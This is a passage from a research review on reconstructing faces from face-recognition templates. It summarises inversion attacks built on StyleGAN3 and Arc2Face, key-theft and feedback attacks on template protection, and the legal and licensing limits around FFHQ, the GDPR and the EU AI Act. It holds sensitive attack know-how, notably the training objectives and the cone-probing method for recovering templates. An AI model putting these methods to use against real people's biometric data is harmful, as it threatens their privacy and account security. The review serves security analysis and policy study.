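Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, trained a small network to convert a template into a StyleGAN3 latent code. They left the part of StyleGAN3 that draws the picture unchanged. If *x* is the template of photograph *I*, *R(x)* is the reconstructed face and *M* is a recogniser, training minimises the average of

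‖I − R(x)‖² + ‖M(I) − M(R(x))‖²

The first term compares pixels and the second compares embeddings. A third network, the critic, learns to distinguish the converted codes from StyleGAN3's own, and training also pushes the converted codes to be harder for the critic to distinguish.

They tested each part of the method on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with ArcFace's threshold set to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The full method produced a match for 86.8% of templates. Without the pixel term, the rate was 80.7%. Without the embedding term, it was 0.07%, which is below the 0.1% expected for photographs of two different people. Without the critic, it was 0.02%, because the codes drifted out of the region where StyleGAN3 generates faces.

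This attacker had full access to the recogniser that made the templates. A weaker attacker, who can only submit pictures to that recogniser and receive their templates, can calculate the second term with a different recogniser. The match rate was then 77.2%. Neither attacker needs a photograph of the victim, but both need other people's photographs and the matching templates to learn how the recogniser's templates relate to faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used about 63,000 photographs from FFHQ.

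### Diffusion models

In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) replaced StyleGAN3 with Arc2Face, a diffusion model that already generates faces from one particular recogniser's embeddings. To use another recogniser's templates, they only needed a single 512-by-512 matrix to convert them into embeddings Arc2Face could use. Learning the matrix from 600 photographs took 0.38 seconds, and the resulting faces matched 90.8% of the ArcFace templates from LFW.

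The next table gives results for faces reconstructed from ArcFace templates and tested on ArcFace and four other recognisers, all at an FMR of 0.1%. Both attackers could only submit pictures to the ArcFace model that produced the templates. The 2023 attacker used ElasticFace for training, so the ElasticFace row does not show how that attack performs on an unfamiliar recogniser. The second column shows how often each recogniser matches two real photographs of the same person.

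| Recogniser under attack | Two real photographs | StyleGAN3 (2023) | Arc2Face (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.4% | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 68.1% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 48.3% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 28.5% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 28.9% | 73.4% |

The Arc2Face reconstructions matched about as often as real photographs did. But the test favours the attacker because it compares each reconstruction with the enrolled picture it came from, while two real photographs differ in pose, light and the person's age.

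In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested reconstructions from ArcFace templates of LFW faces against the original photograph and against other photographs of the same person, again at an FMR of 0.1%. Reconstructions from the 2023 StyleGAN3 method matched 99.9% of the originals but only 69.8% of the other photographs. For CLIP-FTI, the rates were 99.2% and 62.8%. The StyleGAN3 method's score on the originals is higher here than in the 2023 study, so the two testing procedures evidently differ.

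An older type of network that does not use StyleGAN fell only from 99.98% to 98.4%. All the methods received the same templates, so the templates contained enough information to match the other photographs. The StyleGAN methods lost some of that information while producing a more realistic face.

### Templates from an unknown recogniser

A template is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which recogniser made it. Two recognisers may both give similar faces similar templates, but encode those faces differently in the 512 numbers. When Shen and colleagues gave the earlier methods templates from recognisers other than ArcFace, matches fell to about chance.

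GMoE-FTI combines five converters, each trained on a different recogniser. When it generated faces from the templates of six recognisers not used in its training, 25% to 37% of the faces matched the original photograph at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 15% to 17% matched other photographs of the same person.

This result is hard to explain. Shen and colleagues sort recognisers into five types by how their embeddings are distributed, and train one converter per type. ArcFace and ElasticFace belong to the same type, but the ArcFace converter alone matched only 0.08% of ElasticFace templates, which is chance level. An attacker who knows the general shape of a distribution still doesn't know which direction in it represents which face. Until somebody repeats the test and finds out what the combined method is using, it is safer to assume that an attacker needs access to the right recogniser.

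### What template protection changes

Template protection tries to hide a template while still allowing comparison. A service cannot use the one-way scrambling used for passwords, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates and it would destroy their similarity. According to *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of inversion attacks, a stolen protected template should not allow anyone to reconstruct a matching face. A service should also be able to issue several versions for one person that nobody can link together, so that it can cancel a stolen version and issue another even though the person's face stays the same.

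Much template protection depends on secret keys. In *Breaking Template Protection*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) tested an attack by someone who had stolen both the protected templates and their keys. They tested it against BioHashing and MLP-Hash, which transform a template with a key, and against homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare templates without decrypting them. They trained a network to generate faces from what the attacker could obtain.

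When the attacker had both the protected templates and the keys, reconstructions from ArcFace templates of LFW images matched 92.7% of the time for BioHashing, 77.5% for MLP-Hash and 95.9% for homomorphic encryption, at a false match rate of 0.1%. With homomorphic encryption, an attacker who has the key can decrypt the template and recover the original, apart from some rounding. One key often covers everybody in the database, so a leaked key exposes all of them.

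*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) shows that an attacker who gets enough "accept" or "reject" answers from a login system can work out a person's template, even if the key stays secret. The embeddings that the system accepts for one person form a cone around that person's template. Each answer shows whether one test embedding lies inside the cone, and enough test embeddings near its edge determine its centre, which is the template. Encryption does not prevent this, because the system must still give the same answers to recognise people correctly.

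For an embedding of 512 numbers, this basic method takes thousands of attempts on the same account. The attacker must also submit chosen embeddings directly to the matching software, which an ordinary camera app would not allow. A diffusion model of faces reduced the number of attempts by more than 80%, because it provides general information about which embeddings real faces produce. Rahimi and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation. Services can still make the attack much harder by limiting attempts and accepting embeddings only from trusted software.

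### Drawing a chosen person in new pictures

Some generators normally take a person's identity as input. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) builds on Stable Diffusion to generate new portraits of a person from an ArcFace embedding alone. The user needs only one photograph, from which ArcFace calculates the embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Stable Diffusion normally converts each part of a text prompt into a list of 768 numbers. According to *Arc2Avatar* (2025), which uses the model to build 3D heads, Arc2Face pads the embedding with zeros and substitutes it for one word in a fixed prompt.

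The model learnt how embeddings correspond to faces in general from about 42 million photographs, so it can draw someone who was not in the collection. A standard StyleGAN does not take an embedding as input, and a user would have to add that input, as the 2023 attack did.

Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues write that such embeddings "can fully capture the essence of the human face". In the later inversion study, however, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that Arc2Face's reconstructions could show the wrong age and sometimes the wrong ethnicity, and that it reproduced extreme poses and expressions poorly. They suggest that the embedding lacks enough detail about some of these attributes. The generator may also fail to use information the embedding does contain, since its makers trained it to produce varied images from the same embedding. Either way, someone looking at the portrait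 cannot tell which features came from the real person.

Hair is also hard to reconstruct. In the 2023 study, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel mapped which parts of their reconstructed faces brought the embedding close to the original. The eyes mattered most, followed by areas such as the nose and lips, while hair, skin texture and the general shape of the face often mattered little. A recogniser should rely less on these features, because people change their hair and gain or lose weight, but this leaves the generator with little information for reproducing them.

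A reference photograph supplies more facial details, and current chatbots accept one directly. Cooper and Farid's mask-removal test suggests these models can preserve much of a person's identity even when given only part of the face. But editing models also make changes nobody requested, so even a good reference photograph does not guarantee a faithful output.

### Why processing cannot add facts

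Information theory gives a general limit for all these methods. Let *I(A; B)* stand for the amount of information that *B* contains about *A*. If a generator calculates its picture from an input, its training data and random numbers that have nothing to do with the person, then

I(person; picture) ≤ I(person; input and training data)

Under the data processing inequality, computation can rearrange, combine or lose information, but it cannot create information about a particular person. Better generators come closer to the resulting limit on how accurately a face can be reproduced. Raising that limit requires more information about the person, such as a sharper photograph, a second view or training data that includes them.

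Suppose a template contains no information about hair colour except what age and origin suggest, and 70% of people with similar templates have dark hair. A generator that always draws dark hair will be right 70% of the time, and no generator can do better from the template alone. The wrong 30% of portraits will look just as convincing as the rest. The training data improves the guess by showing which hair colour is most common among similar people, but it contains no information about whether this person has it.

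When repeated runs on the same input give different faces, as in the PULSE and mask-removal tests, the features that change are guesses. Features that stay the same may also be guesses, because a strongly biased generator will produce the same guess every time.

### A match is not a likeness

A recogniser can accept a picture that gets much of a person's appearance wrong. On LFW, ArcFace reaches a false match rate of 0.1% at a cosine threshold of 0.24, which allows an angle of about 76 degrees between the two embeddings. A picture can therefore match when only 0.24², or about 6%, of its embedding's squared length lies along the direction of the person's embedding. The threshold can be this loose because the embeddings of strangers are usually close to 90 degrees apart. It separates most people, but it can also accept faces of a different age or sex, such as the male faces that Kim and colleagues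 built to match women.

Common measures of visual similarity also do not establish whether a generator has reproduced a real person's face. Shen and colleagues compared the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth of each reconstruction with the original, using pixel error and a perceptual distance, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Templates given to CLIP-FTI | Matches with the original photograph | Pixel error | Perceptual distance |
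|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, which it was trained on | 99.2% | 0.051 | 0.236 |
| AdaFace, which it was not | 0.06% | 0.039 | 0.229 |

The AdaFace reconstructions show the wrong people but score better on both measures of appearance. This is probably because the method produces a bland, typical face when it cannot decode the template, and a typical face is never very different from anyone's. In a better test, people who know the person would try to pick the reconstruction out of a set of similar faces.

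How much the difference matters depends on what the attacker wants. A match is enough to enter an account. An attacker who wants to find out who a stolen template belongs to may not need to generate a face, because if they can run the same recogniser, they can compare the template directly with named photographs from the web. The photograph that matches will show the person's real hair, skin and age.

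## What do notices against identifying real people achieve?

Once people have downloaded a generator or a set of photographs, its publisher has little control over how they use it. Publishers therefore often include a notice or model card describing proper uses. A notice against identifying real people may mean that the model cannot do this, that it does it unreliably, that the publisher never tested it, or that people must not use the model this way.

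These meanings need different evidence. A single success disproves a claim of impossibility, as when people recognised Obama in the pixels that PULSE's model card described as useless for recognition. A claim of unreliability needs error rates. If the publisher never ran a test, the notice is only a reason for caution. No experiment can refute a prohibition, so it has to be judged by who obeys it and who can enforce it.

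### The notice on FFHQ

On its page for *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, NVIDIA says that the dataset "is not intended for, and should not be used for," developing or improving face recognition. NVIDIA does not claim that the photographs would work badly for this purpose.

NVIDIA's researchers added this notice on 8 March 2022, about three years after publishing the photographs, according to *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023). By August 2023, Google Scholar listed more than 2,600 papers that used or mentioned FFHQ. Harvey also found over 255 patent publications, most of them about generating images, though one Chinese patent used FFHQ to sharpen faces for recognition.

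Whether a dataset predates the notice matters when judging the nine synthetic datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested for leakage. All nine were made to train or test recognisers, and six came from generators trained at least partly on FFHQ. Of those six, SynFace and SynMulti-PIE date from 2021, before the notice. The other four (IDiff-Face, DCFace, HyperFace and Digi2Real) appeared in 2023 or later.

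Whether those four went against the notice depends on its purpose, which NVIDIA does not explain. If it is meant to protect the people in the photographs, the harm may be small. None of the six sets scored above 38.8 against FFHQ on the identity-level leakage measure, where 50 is the warning level, and a recogniser trained on invented people needs fewer photographs of real ones. If it is meant to keep FFHQ from contributing to better face recognition, all four went against it, however little their pictures resemble anyone. The notice does not mention models trained on the photographs, so the makers of a synthetic set could argue that it does not cover them.

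### Removing a photograph

NVIDIA offers to remove photographs from FFHQ, but the process depends on the person who uploaded them. That person must first delete the photograph from Flickr, make it private, tag it "no_cv" to refuse its use in computer vision, or choose a licence that forbids adaptation. They then email NVIDIA their Flickr username, and NVIDIA promises to check their photographs and update the dataset. The page's search tool also works by username. A wedding guest who appears in somebody else's picture would have to know who uploaded it and persuade them to act.

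Changing the photograph on Flickr does not remove it from the dataset, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies. Harvey checked all 67,646 source photographs and found that 3,262 were no longer public in 2019. By August 2023 the number had reached 7,734, or 11%, and they were still in the dataset. Some of their owners may simply have closed their accounts, so the number does not measure how many people objected to FFHQ. Even a successful request to NVIDIA changes only NVIDIA's copy. Harvey found other copies in at least three repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A generator already trained on a photograph also stays the same unless somebody retrains it.

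### NVIDIA's model cards

NVIDIA's model cards for its *StyleGAN3 pretrained models* and *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* contain no warning against identifying people. NVIDIA lists StyleGAN3's intended use as content generation, with Adobe Photoshop as an example, and its intended users as people reproducing research results. It restricts both generators to non-commercial use and lists their application as "Synthetic Data Generation". Someone making synthetic faces to train a recogniser can therefore cite the model card in support, even though the FFHQ page says not to do this.

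The privacy answers are the same on both cards, and they fit poorly with what NVIDIA and Harvey report about FFHQ.

| Question on the card | NVIDIA's answer | What is known about FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Can people generate or reverse engineer personal information? | None | NVIDIA reports no test |
| Did NVIDIA collect any personal information directly? | Not collected by NVIDIA | Its researchers downloaded the photographs from Flickr |
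| Did people consent to the use of personal information? | Not applicable | Harvey found no explicit consent |
| Can people have their data deleted? | Yes | They can ask NVIDIA to remove photographs from the dataset |

NVIDIA's answer of "None" may be right if personal information means names and addresses, since StyleGAN produces only pictures. If it includes recognisable faces, the answer needs evidence. The only performance measure on the StyleGAN3 card is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a generator could score well while copying some of its training photographs.

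The leakage studies compared generated faces with training photographs. Their averages support NVIDIA's answer for most people in FFHQ, but cannot rule out a few copies like those Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found. Another reason for doubt is that some people probably appear several times, although NVIDIA made sure that no image does. By Harvey's figures, the photographs came from only 14,522 Flickr accounts, nearly five per account on average. Even so, few people are likely to appear in hundreds of photographs, as those exposed in Webster and colleagues' tests did.

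NVIDIA's card for StyleGAN3 also lists the model's known risks as "None Known" and describes how it works as "Recognizes different classes of objects", which fits a classifier rather than an image generator. Whoever filled in the card evidently did not check it closely, so its one-word answers on privacy deserve little weight unless a test supports them.

Some StyleGAN researchers have described identification as a possible benefit. *Ethics and Social Impact*, a statement on the website of Rameen Abdal, the first author of *Image2StyleGAN*, lists "security and identification" among the possible uses of StyleGAN tools. Its examples include enlarging small pictures, filling in hidden parts of a face, making facial composites and building robust recognisers. It also advises caution about edited pictures of people who have not consented.

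A generator might help a witness express their memory of a face in a facial composite. A generator that enlarges a tiny face or fills in a hidden mouth has no such source for the missing detail, as the tests of PULSE and of mask removal showed. Using StyleGAN to build better recognisers may work, but this use is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's notice if the generator was trained on FFHQ.

### How people treat restrictions on other datasets

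*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the best evidence on whether people obey such restrictions. Peng and colleagues examined 946 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in April 2019 after criticism. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 still used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, counting derivatives, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses overall. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they could not find every derivative.

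The withdrawals had little effect, partly because cleaned or cropped versions remained online and the creators never clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft said it had taken down MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". IDiff-Face, which generates synthetic faces, still takes its identities from a recogniser trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of that dataset.

Restrictions on a dataset also tend not to carry over to models trained on it. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. The third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), gained a disclaimer in 2019 that nobody should use it to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose advertising cited their LFW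 results.

Notices may still prevent some use of these datasets, but nobody knows how much, because a count of violations leaves out researchers who read a notice and pick another dataset. Peng and colleagues propose sharing the responsibility. For example, conference committees could check which datasets a paper uses, as they might check its references for retracted work.

### What a licence can enforce

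FFHQ's Creative Commons licence requires users to credit NVIDIA, mark any changes, share derivative works under the same licence and keep to non-commercial purposes. The notice about face recognition appears elsewhere on the page and is not one of these conditions, so a university could probably ignore it and develop a recogniser with FFHQ while meeting every listed condition.

A non-commercial restriction also does not reliably separate harmless uses from harmful ones. One version of NVIDIA's source-code licence defines "non-commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only". Under that wording, a game company could not use the generator to draw characters, but a laboratory could use it to study how to reconstruct real people's faces from stolen templates. Police could not use it in an investigation, though Peng and colleagues point out that a ban on commercial use without that definition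 may not restrict governments at all.

It is unclear whether a restriction on photographs also applies to a model trained on them. Peng and colleagues found 14 discussion threads asking about this. Representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two widely used machine learning tools, said that commercial use of such models was generally acceptable but would not give an official answer. A licence can settle the question by covering trained models explicitly, as the Montreal Data License allows. Copyright licences still do little for the person in the picture, who usually doesn't hold the copyright and so cannot enforce the licence.

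### When does a model contain personal data?

European data protection law gives that person rights of their own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which includes photographs of identifiable people, but not to anonymous information. A trained generator consists of parameters, not photographs, so it is not obvious whether the generator counts as personal data or anonymous information.

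The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, and a model qualifies only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that using the model could reveal such data, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

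A model designed to reproduce people from its training data cannot be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a generator adapted to mimic one person's voice. By the same reasoning, the StyleGAN that Roich and colleagues tuned to reproduce 12 people contains personal data about them. The generators behind SFace2 and IDNet, two of the leaking datasets, would be hard to classify as anonymous.

The standard StyleGAN trained on FFHQ has a better case for being anonymous, but "None" on a model card would not prove it. The EDPB expects authorities to examine documentation, including the developer's measures against extraction and the model's resistance to known attacks. A low average leakage score would help, though the law protects each individual. The model's ability to reproduce a new photograph is weak evidence about whether it is anonymous, because the information about the person comes from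 that photograph. Somebody who feeds in a stranger's portrait may still have to comply with the GDPR when handling that portrait.

The consequences of training a model unlawfully depend on whether personal data remains in it. If it does, another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect its later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, so authorities have a strong reason to ask them for proof.

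### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover collecting faces to train a generator of fictitious people. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) likewise reports that the ban does not cover databases that nobody uses to recognise people. But the ban can apply even if recognition is only one of a database's purposes, so a notice like FFHQ's would not protect a publisher whose database is in fact used for recognition.

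The GDPR still applies to the photographs, and authorities have enforced it against scraping images for face recognition. Italy and France each fined the face search company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024.

A model card can affect a developer's duties under the AI Act. The Act's current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption would probably cover many of the attacks in the research literature, but a company could not claim it by describing a product as research.

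If another company makes a generator part of a high-risk system, such as one that identifies people at a distance, that company takes on the provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help it with documentation and technical access. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the developer avoids this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Such a notice therefore benefits the developer even if nobody obeys it. The high-risk rules for these uses apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

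Other duties apply to the images themselves. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* says that providers must mark generated images in a form that software can detect, and that anyone deploying a system to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act's definition of a deepfake, quoted in interface's *Position Statement*, covers content that "resembles existing persons". A StyleGAN portrait of an invented person would normally need only the mark, while a realistic edit of a real person's photograph could also require disclosure. The definition does not require the resemblance to be deliberate, which leaves some doubt about whether an invented face that happens to look like a real person counts as a deepfake.

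Under the EU AI Act, providers can no longer rely on a notice where sexual images are concerned. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers products designed for this. It also covers any product that can foreseeably and repeatedly do it without significant technical changes, unless the provider has adequate technical safeguards and corrects reported misuse. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A general image editor that accepts photographs of real people therefore needs working safeguards, whatever its terms of use forbid. The published StyleGAN face models generate little more than heads, so they would need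 substantial changes before the ban applied to them.
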